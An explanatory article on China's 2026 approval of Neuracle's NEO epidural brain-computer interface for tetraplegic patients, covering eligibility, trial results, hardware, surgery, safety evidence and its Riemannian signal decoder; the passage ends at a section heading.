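# China's approval of the NEO brain implant for commercial use

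## What China approved and when

On 13 March 2026 China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, registered a brain implant called NEO (Neural Electronic Opportunity) for sale. Neuracle, a Shanghai company, developed it with Tsinghua University. NEO lets some people who have lost the use of their hands after a neck injury close a powered glove by imagining a grasp. It is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity, works out what the user intends and sends a command to a device. Researchers have tested BCI implants in people for decades, as Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* points out, but only in clinical trials. Most coverage called the approval a world first, though that depends on which devices one counts.

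The system is registered as an "implantable BCI hand motor function compensation system". "Compensation" here means that the glove does the gripping that the hand cannot do; no part of the system repairs the spinal cord. Neuracle received the certificate on the day of the announcement, a Friday, according to *Shanghai enterprise gets world's first approval for implantable BMI medical device* (Zhou, 2026). ("BMI", for brain-machine interface, is another name for a BCI.) GMT8 Press' *The first invasive brain-computer interface medical device has been approved*, an English translation of the NMPA's notice, lists what the certificate covers: the implant, a set of electrodes, a unit that sends and receives the signals, the air-driven glove, disposable surgical tools, and software for decoding brain signals, medical testing and clinical management, with a separate program for each. China puts the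 system in Class III, its highest-risk class of medical device, which only the national regulator can approve.

The approval covers only adults aged 18 to 60 with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) caused by a spinal cord injury in the neck. The injury must be between levels C2 and C6, with a severity grade from A to C. Patients must have been diagnosed more than a year earlier, and their condition must have been stable for at least six months after standard treatment. They must be unable to grasp with their hands but still have some use of their upper arms. CGTN (2026), China's English-language state broadcaster, reported the same conditions.

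The summary of *全球首例获批植入式脑机接口NEO完成商业化手术，面向脊髓损伤患者* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives a different age range, 18 to 65, as though it applied to the approved product. The body of the article correctly attributes this range to the clinical trial that supported the application. A 62-year-old patient could therefore have joined the trial but falls outside the approval. The trial also required normal function in the brain's movement areas, normal cognition and a willingness to follow the programme, none of which the NMPA's notice mentions. Surgeons will presumably still check for all three, since the system could hardly work without them.

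### From first implant to first sale

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | First implantation of NEO in a person, at Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing |
| August 2024 | NEO enters the NMPA's special review procedure for innovative devices |
| May 2025 | Start of the registration trial, the 32-patient study run to support the application |
| 13 March 2026 | The NMPA registers NEO |
| 13 July 2026 | First commercial surgery, at Huashan Hospital, Shanghai |

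NEO went from its first operation on a person to permission for sale in a little under two and a half years, and its registration trial began only ten months before the approval. Shortly after Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, put its device into a first patient in January 2024, scientists on the NEO project told Global Times that they expected to have a product on sale within about two years, which was nearly right. The date of NEO's first implant comes from that newspaper's *Chinese scientists make breakthrough in BCI-assisted rehabilitation trial*. The later steps come from *手握脑机接口“全球首证”冲上市，博睿康距离盈利还有多远？* (周, 2026), which draws on the share prospectus Neuracle filed for its planned stock-market listing.

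The first paid operation took place exactly four months after the approval. The patient had injured their spinal cord in a car accident ten years earlier and had stopped improving with ordinary rehabilitation, according to *World's First* (2026), a notice from Fudan University, to which Huashan Hospital belongs.

In the summer of 2026, several outlets presented the March approval as fresh news, so readers who first saw the story then may have the date wrong. Business Today published *China beats Elon Musk's Neuralink to market* (2026) in India on 15 June. On 20 July, Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *Гонка нейроинтерфейсов выходит за пределы лабораторий*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that China had become the first country to allow commercial use of a brain implant. The Argentine daily La Nación published *Antes que Neuralink, China aprueba su primer chip cerebral* (2026) on 5 August,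 with the headline in the present tense. There was no second approval. The July operation may explain the two later articles, but not the one from June.

Some reports refer to Neuracle, the implant's maker, by a romanized form of its Chinese name. Reuters called it Borui Kang Medical Technology, and the GMT8 Press translation has "BoruiKang".

### Record, decode, act

A BCI of this kind works in three steps. First, electrodes pick up electrical activity in the part of the brain that controls the hand. Software called a decoder then searches this activity for the pattern that goes with an intended movement. NEO's decoder has to distinguish an attempt to grasp from an attempt to let go. Finally, the system turns the result into a command to the glove, which fills with air to close the wearer's fingers or releases them. Other BCIs use much the same first two steps, but their commands move a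 robotic arm or a cursor on a screen.

NEO works only when the user deliberately performs a mental task. This makes it an active system under the classification in *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on informed consent for BCI patients. The other two categories are reactive systems, which pick up the brain's response to an outside stimulus, such as a flashing letter the user is attending to, and passive systems, which monitor the brain while the user does something else. NEO's task is motor imagery, which means imagining or attempting a movement. Motor imagery changes activity in the brain's movement areas even when the limb stays still, and the decoder has to detect that change.

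Using the implant also takes practice. The pattern of brain activity differs from person to person, so the software needs many examples from each patient, and the patient learns to produce the pattern more reliably by watching what the glove does. Mao Ying, the president of Huashan Hospital, has warned that the device does not work as soon as it is implanted. According to 虎嗅网, Mao said patients in the clinical research trained six hours a day for more than a month before they saw marked results.

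### Why the brain still has a signal to give

NEO relies on the fact that a neck injury can paralyse the hand without damaging either the hand or the part of the brain that moves it. In an uninjured person, nerve cells in the motor cortex, a strip of tissue near the top of the brain, send long fibres through the brainstem into the spinal cord. In the lower neck, these fibres pass signals to a second set of nerve cells, whose own fibres run along the arm to the muscles that move the fingers. An injury higher in the neck breaks the route between the two sets of cells, so commands still leave the cortex but don't reach the hand.

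Because the damage is in the neck, the motor cortex remains active. When a person with such an injury tries to pick up a cup, the hand area of the cortex responds, in many cases years after the accident. A BCI picks up these signals in the brain and sends them to a machine, bypassing the damaged spinal cord.

By the same reasoning, the implant would not help someone who has no usable signal where the electrodes sit. That might include people whose accident also destroyed the hand area of the cortex, or whose paralysis comes from a stroke there. This is probably why the trial required a working motor cortex.

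### Levels and grades of injury

Doctors describe a spinal cord injury by its level and grade, and the approval uses both. The level is the lowest segment of the cord at which feeling and strength are still normal on both sides of the body. The neck portion has eight segments, from C1 at the top to C8 at the bottom. A "C5 injury" means that feeling and strength are normal at C5 but impaired below it.

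Each segment serves particular muscles, so the level of an injury gives a fair idea of what a person can do. C5 serves the muscles that bend the elbow, C6 the muscles that bend the wrist back, and C7 the muscles that straighten the elbow. The muscles that curl the fingers depend mainly on C8. Someone with a severe C4 injury can usually shrug the shoulders but do little with the arms. At C5, the person can bring a hand towards the mouth but not hold a spoon. The approval covers injuries at C2 to C6, all above the segment that closes the fingers. It excludes people with injuries at C7 or C8, who tend to keep more use of the hand.

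The grade describes how complete the injury is, on a scale from A to E that the American Spinal Injury Association maintains:

- Grade A is a complete injury, with no feeling or voluntary movement at the very bottom of the cord.
- Grade B means that some feeling survives there, but no movement.
- Grade C means that the person can move some muscles below the injury, though more than half of the key ones are too weak to lift against gravity.
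- In grade D at least half of those muscles are strong enough to do so.
- Grade E is normal function.

The approval covers grades A, B and C, the more severe end of the scale. Grade A is a complete injury, so the line under Scientific American's headline is wrong to say the device is for people with "partial spinal cord injuries". As the article explains, patients must have partial function remaining in the upper arm.

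The last condition, that the patient still has some arm movement, matters because the glove only opens and closes the fingers. The wearer has to move the hand to the cup and then bring the cup to the mouth. A person with a complete injury at C2 or C3 ordinarily has no arm movement, and so would not qualify even though the level and grade of the injury are both within the permitted range. In practice, the top of the C2 to C6 range is open mainly to people with incomplete injuries.

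虎嗅网 cites estimates that more than 3.7 million people in China live with a spinal cord injury and that about 90,000 more are injured each year. The total includes people who don't meet the approval's conditions because their injury is to the chest or lower back and doesn't affect their hands, or because they are too old, too recently injured or too mildly affected. 虎嗅网 treats the 3.7 million as a measure of long-term need and gives no figure for how many patients qualify today.

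### Scoring a hand

The NMPA wrote in its notice that the trial participants' ability to grasp had improved significantly, but it gave no scores. Scores published elsewhere come mostly from the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), which therapists use widely with people recovering from strokes. The patient sits at a table and attempts 19 tasks with one arm. Most involve handling objects of different sizes, weights and shapes, such as lifting wooden blocks onto a shelf, pouring water from one glass into another, or picking up a marble between finger and thumb. In the other three, the patient moves the hand to the mouth, the top of the head and behind the head.

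The examiner scores each task from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the patient could not do any part of the task, 1 means they completed part of it, 2 means they finished it but slowly or with great difficulty, and 3 means the movement was normal. The total for each arm ranges from 0 to 57. Neuracle uses a gain of 6 points as a threshold in reporting its trial. A patient could gain 6 points by going from 0 to 3 on two tasks or by improving one point on each of six tasks. These gains could affect a person's life in rather different ways, but the total alone does not show which occurred.

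ARAT measures how much the system helps when the patient wears the glove with the BCI running, and whether the patient's own movement has returned when the hand is bare. The return of the patient's own movement is a more surprising result for this kind of implant. Neuracle has reported both kinds of result, and the trial's main one, a 100% response rate among the 32 participants, came from tests with the system switched on.

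### The electrodes do not enter the brain

NEO's electrodes lie under the skull but outside the dura mater, the tough membrane between the skull and the brain, so they do not touch the brain. Tsinghua University's *Minimally Invasive Brain Computer Interface helps tetraplegia restore hand functions* likewise describes NEO as an epidural implant that fits in the skull. On the day of the approval, however, Reuters reported that NEO is an invasive system, which it said means electrodes are "inserted directly into the brain, instead of sitting on the surface". The report's next sentence contradicts this by describing the implantation as "extradural", which, like "epidural", means outside the dura mater. The error spread widely through newspapers that ran the Reuters report, including Hong Kong's The Standard, in *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*.

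The mistake probably comes from the word "invasive", which people in the field use loosely. *Consent in flux* uses it for electrodes on the surface of the cortex as well as within it, in contrast to recording from the scalp. The NMPA applies it to NEO, which sits further out than either, presumably because a surgeon has to open the skull to fit it. 周 calls the product "invasive" but the technical approach behind it "semi-invasive", and CGTN uses both "invasive" and "minimally invasive" in one short article, so a reader can't tell from these labels where the electrodes are.

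## The implant on the brain's outer membrane

NEO picks up brain activity through eight round contacts on two flexible strips, four to a strip. Each contact is 3.2 mm wide, and neighbouring contacts are 8 mm apart from centre to centre, so a row of four is about 27 mm long. These figures come from *Reclaiming Hand Functions after Complete Spinal Cord Injury with Epidural Brain-Computer Interface* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024), in which the Tsinghua engineers, surgeons at Xuanwu Hospital and Neuracle staff describe the first patient. Four contacts lie over the motor cortex, and the other four lie just behind it, over the cortex that receives the sense of touch. The contacts can also pass current into the brain, but the team used them only for recording in this study.

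A tunnel through the skull connects the strips to a titanium case about the size of a coin, which holds the electronics and sits in a groove in the bone's outer surface. Tsinghua University, where the design began, gives the case a diameter of 25 mm. *“硬币”入脑，“意念控物”不再虚无缥缈* (陈杰, 2026), an article in a Chinese popular-science newspaper, gives a diameter of 26 mm and a thickness of just under 6 mm. The difference in diameter could come from rounding or from a change between the research device and the product.

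The electronics measure the voltage at each contact 1,000 times a second (1 kHz). A recorder has to sample at least twice as fast as the fastest rhythm it captures, so NEO can in theory record activity up to 500 Hz, or 500 cycles a second. That is ample for recordings from the surface of the brain or the dura, which target frequencies below 300 Hz, according to *Making a case for endovascular approaches for neural recording and stimulation*. This rate is much too slow for the impulses of single nerve cells, which last about a thousandth of a second each, but NEO's contacts are too large and too far from the cells to pick those out anyway.

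### Power without a battery

The implant has no battery and draws power from a coil that the user places on the scalp, where a magnet holds it over a matching coil under the skin. Alternating current in the outer coil produces a changing magnetic field, which passes through the skin and drives a current in the inner coil. The implant runs as long as the two coils are paired. A separate Bluetooth link carries the recordings to a relay on the user's arm. The relay forwards them to a computer, which decodes them and controls the glove wirelessly.

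*脑机接口进入临床应用* (2026), an article in the national newspaper Guangming Daily, explains the reasons for this design. The implant has no battery, so the patient never has to recharge it or have a second operation because a battery has failed. The wireless link also removes the need for a plug through the scalp, which many research implants have used. Liu and colleagues expect fewer infections as a result, since the skin can heal completely over the device. However, the implant works only while the user is wearing the outer coil and the relay.

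Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, have long drawn power through the skin in much the same way. Liu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported such a design in an implanted BCI. However, a 2019 paper they cite, by Benabid and colleagues, describes a wireless epidural implant in another tetraplegic patient, so at least the wireless part was not new.

### The operation

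The implant has only eight contacts, too few to cover a wide area, so the surgeons have to find the hand area of the patient's brain before they open the skull. The team scanned the first patient during two tasks using functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow where the brain is active. In one, he imagined grasping when a picture prompted him, which showed where his brain organised the movement. In the other, an experimenter closed and opened his hand while he attended to the feeling, which showed how much sensation still reached the brain.

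The team laid the active regions over a three-dimensional model of his brain and tried out electrode positions on screen. They then used a CT scan to find where the skull was thick enough to hold the titanium case. They loaded the plan into a navigation system that guided the surgeons during the operation.

The surgeons operated in October 2023, with the patient under general anaesthesia. They worked on the left side of the head because the left half of the brain controls the right hand. They cut the scalp, removed a round piece of skull and sewed the two strips to the dura at the planned positions, without cutting through the dura. They then put the bone back, ground a groove 3 to 4 mm deep in the outside of the skull, screwed the case into it and closed the skin. If the case is nearly 6 mm thick, it presumably protrudes a couple of millimetres from the bone, under the scalp.

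陈杰 describes a smaller procedure, in which the surgeon makes the groove, opens a tiny puncture hole and places the electrodes through it, all in an hour and a half. The method may have changed since 2023. The first operation required a larger opening in the bone because surgeons had to sew down two strips, each nearly 3 cm long.

After the surgery, the team combined new CT images with the earlier MRI to check where the contacts were. Two of the four contacts on the movement side and two of the four on the touch side covered the areas that had been most active when the patient imagined moving his hand. The other four were further from the centre of activity.

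### Why distance blurs the signal

When a nerve cell receives a signal from another, it drives a tiny current through the tissue around it. An electrode measures the voltage that these currents produce together. A response that shows up on the scalp is about half a million times as strong as a single cell's contribution, based on figures in *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026).

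An electrode resting on the cortex is much closer to the cells directly below it than to cells a centimetre to the side, so it mainly picks up the near ones. An electrode on the scalp is at more similar distances from the two groups, so their signals merge. The layers in between add to the blurring. The fluid around the brain conducts electricity very well and bone conducts it very badly, so much of the current spreads sideways through the fluid instead of passing straight up through the skull.

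In *Changes in scalp potentials and spatial smoothing effects of inclusion of dura*, Ramon, Garguilo and colleagues (2014) estimated this with a computer model of one woman's head. In the model, the fluid conducts about 25 times as well as the dura and nearly 250 times as well as hard skull bone. They filled the cortex with 144,000 small current sources of random strength and calculated the voltages at each layer. The spread of the voltages (their standard deviation) was 22.8 microvolts at the cortex, 7.7 on the outside of the dura, 5.2 on the outside of the skull and 4.5 on the scalp. A voltage map of the cortex clearly showed the brain's folds. On the dura the folds had smoothed out, though plenty of smaller detail remained, and on the scalp almost everything had merged into one large patch.

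In the model, the signal has already fallen by two-thirds when it reaches an electrode on the dura, and the skull and scalp together remove less than half of what is left. This is less favourable to NEO than the usual account, which treats the skull as the main barrier. The model probably exaggerates the first loss because its sources vary independently from one cubic millimetre to the next, and a pattern that fine fades very quickly with distance. During a real movement, larger patches of cortex act together.

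Measurements in people suggest that the dura has little effect on the signal from electrodes as large as NEO's. *Characterization of the effects of the human dura* (Bundy et al., 2014) compared recordings taken simultaneously from both sides of the membrane while patients rested. With contacts 75 micrometres wide, about the width of a hair, the signal was clearly stronger under the dura. With contacts 2 mm wide, the difference was so small that the researchers doubted it would matter to a BCI. A wide contact averages the voltage over its whole surface, so it would miss most of the fine detail even if it touched the brain.

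*Gain of the human dura in vivo* supports the same conclusion. It measured how much the dura weakens brain signals and found that this did not impair the detection of movement signals at the noise levels of ordinary clinical equipment. With noisier equipment, electrodes under the dura performed better.

### Four places to record from

The table compares NEO's position with the three main alternatives. The scalp and epidural frequencies are those Liu and colleagues found in the first patient. The subdural figures come from *Making a case for endovascular approaches for neural recording and stimulation*, and the scalp spacing from *Sub-Scalp EEG for Sensorimotor Brain-Computer Interface* (2025).

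| Electrode position | Useful frequencies | Spatial detail | What the surgeon opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the scalp | Up to about 40 Hz | Coarse; the best spacing between electrodes is tens of millimetres | Nothing |
| On the dura (epidural, as in NEO) | Beyond 200 Hz | Between scalp and subdural | The skull |
| Under the dura, on the brain (subdural) | Up to about 300 Hz | Areas as small as 0.5 to 5 mm | The skull and dura |
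| Inside the cortex | Up to several thousand Hz, including impulses of single cells | Individual cells | The skull and dura; the electrodes also pierce the brain |

High-frequency brain activity fades most with distance. It is weak to begin with, and only small patches of cortex are synchronized at high frequencies, so from far away the peaks of one patch cancel the troughs of the next. Recording this activity better is the main advantage NEO gains from being under the skull. In Guangming Daily, Hong Bo, who leads the Tsinghua team, compared the electrodes to an ear pressed against the wall of a meeting room, which hears far more than an ear outside the building and doesn't disturb the people inside.

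Liu and colleagues compared scalp and epidural recordings from the same man. Their subdural recordings were published data from other people, so some of the difference between epidural and subdural signals may come from the people rather than the electrodes. The epidural signal was weaker than the subdural signal at most frequencies, but clearly stronger than the scalp signal between 20 and 75 Hz. The similarity between signals at two contacts fell fastest with distance under the dura and slowest on the scalp, where even widely separated electrodes recorded much the same signal. The epidural contacts fell in between.

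### Nine months of recordings from one patient

Liu and colleagues averaged signals recorded at the dura during 1,700 attempts at imagined grasping by the first patient and compared them with signals at rest. When he imagined the grasp, activity between 15 and 50 Hz weakened and activity above 50 Hz strengthened. Subdural recordings show the same two changes. At rest, large groups of cells in the motor cortex tend to fluctuate together in slow rhythms. When a person prepares to move, the groups become less synchronized and the rhythm fades. The faster activity reflects how active the nearby cells are. The team found no significant change above 40 Hz on the patient's scalp, so a decoder using scalp signals would have had only the lower-frequency change.

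The signal also improved over nine months of home use, with the response between 55 and 95 Hz rising at all eight contacts. Implants usually get worse with time. Electrodes inside the cortex can shift, and scar tissue forms around them, which weakens the signal and forces users to recalibrate often. But the studies the paper cites for this decline are mostly of monkeys and rats, so they are not directly comparable to a man using a device at home.

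Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to the patient's training. That is plausible, because he practised constantly and the response to imagined movement grew relative to rest. But the fast activity also increased while he was resting, which practice at imagining a grasp doesn't obviously explain. Part of the rise may have come from the contacts or the tissue around them, for example if the contacts settled more closely against the dura. With one patient and no comparison group, the two causes are hard to separate. It is also unclear which part of the brain gave the best signal, because the paper places the contact with the strongest response, number 8, over the touch area in one passage and over the motor cortex in another.

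The team also tracked impedance, each contact's resistance to alternating current. Impedance usually rises as the body forms tissue around an implant, and a continued rise would eventually weaken the signal. In this patient, it rose slightly at first and levelled off after about 15 weeks, which suggests that healing around the strips had finished by then.

The team first tested NEO in white pigs. Tsinghua University reports that the implant recorded stably over a long period and left the nerve cells of the cortex intact. The second finding is more valuable because researchers can examine an animal's brain tissue under the electrodes after death, which they cannot do with a living patient. The university doesn't say how many pigs were tested or how long the recordings lasted. The tests could show that the hardware survives in a body, but not whether it can detect an imagined grasp, because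 pigs can't be asked to imagine one.

During the first commercial operation in July 2026, the epidural signal was stable and of good quality, according to 虎嗅网. This confirms that the strips worked when the surgeons implanted them, which is a much easier test than working for nine months at home.

### What eight channels can and cannot do

虎嗅网's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (2026) describes NEO's signal resolution as far below that of Neuralink's implant, whose electrodes enter the cortex, and attributes Neuracle's early approval to a more pragmatic choice of technology. The choice suits this task because a grasp involves the whole hand and activates a patch of cortex large enough for several of NEO's contacts to detect. The decoder only has to distinguish one state of the hand from another, which it can do from eight low-resolution channels with a reported accuracy above 90%.

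Individual fingers are harder to distinguish because their areas in the motor cortex overlap heavily, with centres only a few millimetres apart. A contact 3.2 mm wide averages signals from several fingers, and the next contact, 8 mm away, may be outside the hand area. Speech would need more channels and a different operation, because the areas that move the lips, tongue and larynx lie several centimetres further down the side of the brain, where NEO has no electrodes.

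More contacts on the dura would capture somewhat more detail. *Sub-Scalp EEG for Sensorimotor Brain-Computer Interface* cites work on electrodes under the skull in which the best spacing was as small as 1.25 mm, so NEO's 8 mm spacing misses some detail. But denser grids need smaller contacts, and Bundy and colleagues found that small contacts lose the most by staying outside the dura. Designers who want much more detail therefore tend to place electrodes beneath it. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025), for example, describes a chip that records through 1,024 channels. Neuracle could not raise NEO's channel count very far without giving up some of the benefits of its gentler position outside the dura.

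### Is it safer?

The argument for lower risk is that an electrode that never touches the brain can't tear its blood vessels or scar its tissue. With the dura closed, the fluid around the brain should not leak out, and infection has one more barrier to cross. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) used epidural grids in epilepsy patients. In *Epidural grid, a new methodology of invasive intracranial EEG monitoring*, they give leaks and direct irritation of the cortex as reasons to avoid opening the membrane, though they put this cautiously, as something surgeons think likely.

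Liu and colleagues write more confidently that epidural recording is safer than recording inside the cortex, and that subdural electrodes carry a higher risk of bleeding and swelling. For the first claim they cite a review that compared epidural electrodes with subdural ones, not with electrodes inside the cortex. They cite the same review for the second claim, along with a study of subdural complications, but the review found similar kinds of serious complications in both groups. NEO may well be safer than either alternative, but the review is weak evidence for that.

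The infection rates quoted for subdural electrodes don't settle the question either. *Epidural electrocorticography for monitoring of arousal in locked-in state* cites a study in which 24 of 187 patients with subdural grids developed an infection. The grids were temporary, typically with cables running out through the skin, and complications were more common with more than 60 contacts or more than ten days of recording. NEO has eight contacts and no cable through the skin, so it would keep much of its advantage over those grids even if its strips lay under the dura.

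Evidence from epilepsy surgery also suggests that an implant's risk depends on more than whether it touches the brain. Phillips and colleagues report that many hospitals now prefer thin depth electrodes to surface grids, partly because depth electrodes cause less bleeding and infection, even though they go into the brain. Surgeons can insert them through small holes in the skull, whereas a grid needs a large opening. NEO's strips are smaller than most grids, but the first patient's surgeons still had to remove and replace a piece of bone.

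Results in people so far are encouraging. 虎嗅网 reports no related adverse events among the 32 patients in the registration trial. But a trial that small would have about a one in five chance of missing a complication that affects one patient in 20. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the evidence on several other kinds of implant and found small patient groups, some of them overlapping, and incomplete long-term follow-up throughout. It concluded that doctors should not yet treat any type of implanted BCI as generally safe.

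### How long will it last?

Guangming Daily writes that the battery-free design lays the foundation for reliable lifelong use. The claim that the casing will last 20 years is based on accelerated ageing, in which engineers keep a device hotter than the body so that chemical wear happens faster. A common rule of thumb is that the rate of wear doubles with every 10°C increase. At 67°C, 30 degrees above body temperature, a device would age eight times as fast, so two and a half years in the laboratory would be equivalent to 20 in the body.

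Such tests are good at finding seals that let in moisture and materials that slowly break down. They are less informative about problems that heat doesn't speed up in the same way, such as a knock to the head, a lead that bends slightly each day or the body's reaction to the strips. A casing can also outlast the electrodes attached to it.

Human experience is still short by comparison, as the first patient received his implant in October 2023 and nobody has lived with NEO for much more than three years. *上海首例NEO脑机接口植入患者术后两周年，他的生活有了哪些变化？* (Yicai, 2026) followed a man it calls Xiao Dong, who in November 2024 became the first patient in Shanghai to receive the implant. Two years later he was still training with the system at home for about an hour and a half a day, which is good evidence that the hardware can withstand regular use for that long. The 32 trial patients received their implants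 in 2025, and the 12 commercial patients Yicai had counted by early November 2026 had all had the device for less than four months.

The approval covers patients as young as 18. Someone who receives NEO at that age could need it for 40 years or more, and would probably have at least one operation to replace it even if the casing lasts as long as the tests predict.

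## How software turns brain signals into a grasp

NEO's software checks ten times a second whether the patient is imagining a grasp. It filters the recordings into three frequency bands and summarises each short stretch of signal as a grid of numbers called a covariance matrix. It then estimates the probability of a grasp from that matrix and combines the estimate with earlier ones before sending a command to the glove. The first version of *Reclaiming Motor Functions after Complete Spinal Cord Injury*, a preprint by Liu, Shan and colleagues on the first patient, described these steps in September 2024.

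The decoder is a small machine-learning model with a few hundred adjustable numbers at most. It learns them from about ten minutes of recordings from the one person who will use it.

Neither the NMPA's notice nor Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) names a decoding method, so it is unclear whether the product on sale uses the same one. The product's software is probably based on the published decoder, since the same team developed both. But Neuracle had eight months to change the software between the preprint and the start of the registration trial, so the results below are those of the research system.

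### Three bands and one matrix

The software first filters the brain signals, keeping only 15 to 30 Hz and 35 to 50 Hz, which weaken during an imagined grasp, and 55 to 95 Hz, which strengthens. Liu and colleagues chose these bands by measuring how well each candidate separated grasping from rest. For each band, they divided the distance between the average recordings of the two states by the typical spread within each state. They used one man's recordings, so the best bands for another patient might differ somewhat.

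The software keeps the wave itself in the two lower bands, but in the highest band it keeps only the envelope, a line that tracks the wave's strength over time.

Eight contacts and three bands give 24 filtered signals. Let Z be a table with a row for each signal and a column for each moment. Multiplying Z by its transpose gives the covariance matrix, ZZᵀ, which is 24 by 24. Each number on the diagonal measures the power of one signal, and each of the others measures how closely two signals rise and fall together. Because the matrix is symmetric, it contains 300 different numbers. The real matrix may be slightly smaller, since one of the methods the team tested for comparison used seven channels. The software then keeps only the components that account for 99% of the variance.

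The matrix therefore records both how strong the activity is and how it is spread across the contacts. Two events can produce equally strong signals but different patterns, and that difference matters when the patient eats.

### The distance between two matrices

Simple subtraction is a poor way to compare brain signals. A rise in power from 10 units to 20 is a doubling, while a rise from 100 to 110 is only a tenth, yet the difference is 10 in both cases. NEO's decoder uses a distance that depends on ratios. For two covariance matrices A and B with n rows each, it is

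δ(A, B) = √[(log λ₁)² + (log λ₂)² + … + (log λₙ)²]

where λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B. Multiplying B by the inverse of A is the matrix version of dividing B by A. The eigenvalues are the ratios between the power in B and the power in A, measured along n particular combinations of the signals. If the two matrices are identical, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and so is the distance. A doubling counts as much as a halving, because their logarithms differ only in sign.

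Mathematicians call this a Riemannian distance. Covariance matrices form a curved space, and δ is the length of the shortest path within that space between two of them, as *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) explains. Researchers have used the approach widely with scalp recordings (EEG). *Riemannian Geometry for the classification of brain states with intracortical brain-computer interfaces* (2025) applies it to recordings from electrodes inside the cortex.

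The main advantage of this distance is that it stays the same if both matrices are rescaled together. For example, if the power of a single signal is 10 at rest and 20 during a grasp, the ratio is 2 and the distance is log 2, or about 0.69. If an amplifier triples both values, to 30 and 60, the ratio is unchanged, so the distance is too.

The same holds for many signals, even if they are mixed with one another as well as rescaled. Suppose an invertible matrix M describes the change, so that A becomes MAMᵀ and B becomes MBMᵀ. The inverse of the new A times the new B works out as

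(Mᵀ)⁻¹ (A⁻¹B) Mᵀ

because the M and M⁻¹ in the middle cancel. A matrix of this form always has the same eigenvalues as A⁻¹B, so the distance does not change. *A Plug&Play P300 BCI Using Information Geometry* (2014) draws the practical conclusion that no reversible linear operation on the electrode signals affects the distance.

This appealed to Liu and colleagues because each contact picks up a blend of activity from many places in the cortex. If the blending is reversible, two brain states are exactly as far apart in the recordings as they are in the brain, so the software doesn't need to identify what each source contributed. This is an idealisation, because a reversible blend needs as many sources as contacts, and NEO has eight contacts over a very large number of nerve cells. It also fails for the highest band, where the software uses the signal's envelope, because the envelope of two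 blended waves isn't the same blend of their separate envelopes. Changes in the signal strength at a single contact still cancel out.

### Ten minutes of calibration

The simplest classifier based on this distance averages the training matrices for each state and assigns a new matrix to the nearer average. *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2018) describes one such classifier. NEO's published decoder also finds the average of all the training matrices, defined as the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to them. It then projects every matrix onto a flat space that touches the curved one at that point. A street map similarly treats a small part of the globe as flat.

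Ordinary statistical methods work in the flat space, and the team chose one of the simplest, logistic regression. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Calibration mainly means finding the weights.

The software learns from two sessions of 15 trials. In each trial the patient imagines moving his hand for five seconds, gets feedback and then rests for five seconds. No decoder exists during the first session, so the system gives random feedback that simulates 85% accuracy. The software then trains a provisional decoder on that session and uses it to give real feedback in the second. The decoder makes one prediction during each of the five seconds of imagined movement, and the glove moves only if enough of them are correct, from three of the five on the easy setting to all five on the hard one. Finally, the software trains the decoder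 on both sessions together, and the team keeps that version unchanged.

Training uses much less than ten minutes of signal. The fast activity fades as the patient keeps imagining a grasp, so the team used only the first 1.5 seconds of each attempt, along with all five seconds of rest. Thirty trials therefore provide 45 seconds of imagined grasping and two and a half minutes of rest. The team cut these recordings into half-second pieces, giving 90 examples of a grasp and 300 of rest. A classifier with up to 300 weights to find could easily learn accidental details of such a small sample. The team limited this with regularisation, which penalises large weights, and set the size of the penalty by repeatedly training on nine-tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth.

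### When the signal changes over months

The first patient's fast activity grew both at rest and during imagined grasping, which could have made a decoder fixed at the start less accurate. Liu and colleagues call their distance measure scale-invariant and write that the growth had minimal impact on it. However, the measure is invariant only when both of the matrices it compares change together. A decoder fixed at calibration compares new recordings with an average from the calibration day, so the growth affects only the new recordings.

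The single-signal example shows the problem, again with made-up numbers. At calibration the power is 10 at rest and 20 during a grasp, and the decoder sets its boundary at about 14, midway between them in ratio terms. Months later all the power readings are 1.5 times as high, so rest is at 15 and a grasp at 30. The ratio between the two states is still 2, and they are as easy to tell apart as before. But rest is now above the old boundary, so the decoder would classify it as a grasp. In the formula, multiplying B alone by 1.5 multiplies every eigenvalue by 1.5, which changes the distance from A.

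Other BCI researchers commonly deal with this by re-centring, which means dividing each day's recordings by that day's average. *Physics-informed and Unsupervised Riemannian Domain Adaptation for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the formula as C̄^(−½) C C̄^(−½), where C is one covariance matrix and C̄ is the average for the person or session. In the example, the average is 14.1 on the first day and 21.2 on the later one. Dividing by these puts rest at 0.71 and a grasp at 1.41 on both days, so the old boundary works again. *Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation on EEG data* (2024) calls re-centring the go-to approach for such shifts, and *Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) describes aligning recordings by their daily average as standard for differences between days.

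The first version of the NEO preprint describes no such correction. The team trained the model, left it unchanged, and had the patient repeat the calibration task every month to test its performance. They also measured how far each month's data had drifted from the training data. The Riemannian features drifted, but less than those of a simpler linear method. Liu and colleagues have revised the preprint at least five times, and a later version repeats the claim about minimal impact.

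There may be a practical reason to leave out re-centring, which relies on each day containing a similar mix of rest and grasping. If a patient at home rests nearly all morning, the average shifts towards rest and the correction misaligns the data. Recalibrating with set periods of grasping and rest would avoid this but take a few minutes.

The fixed decoder still worked, and its scores improved. Logarithms soften the effect of growth, since a 50% rise adds only about 0.4 to each logarithm. The patient's response to imagined grasping also grew relative to rest, which moved the two states further apart. He could see how the decoder responded while he practised, so he may have learned to produce signals that suited it. The mathematics alone doesn't guarantee long-term stability, so the evidence for it is the monthly scores.

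### Why one noisy window does not close the glove

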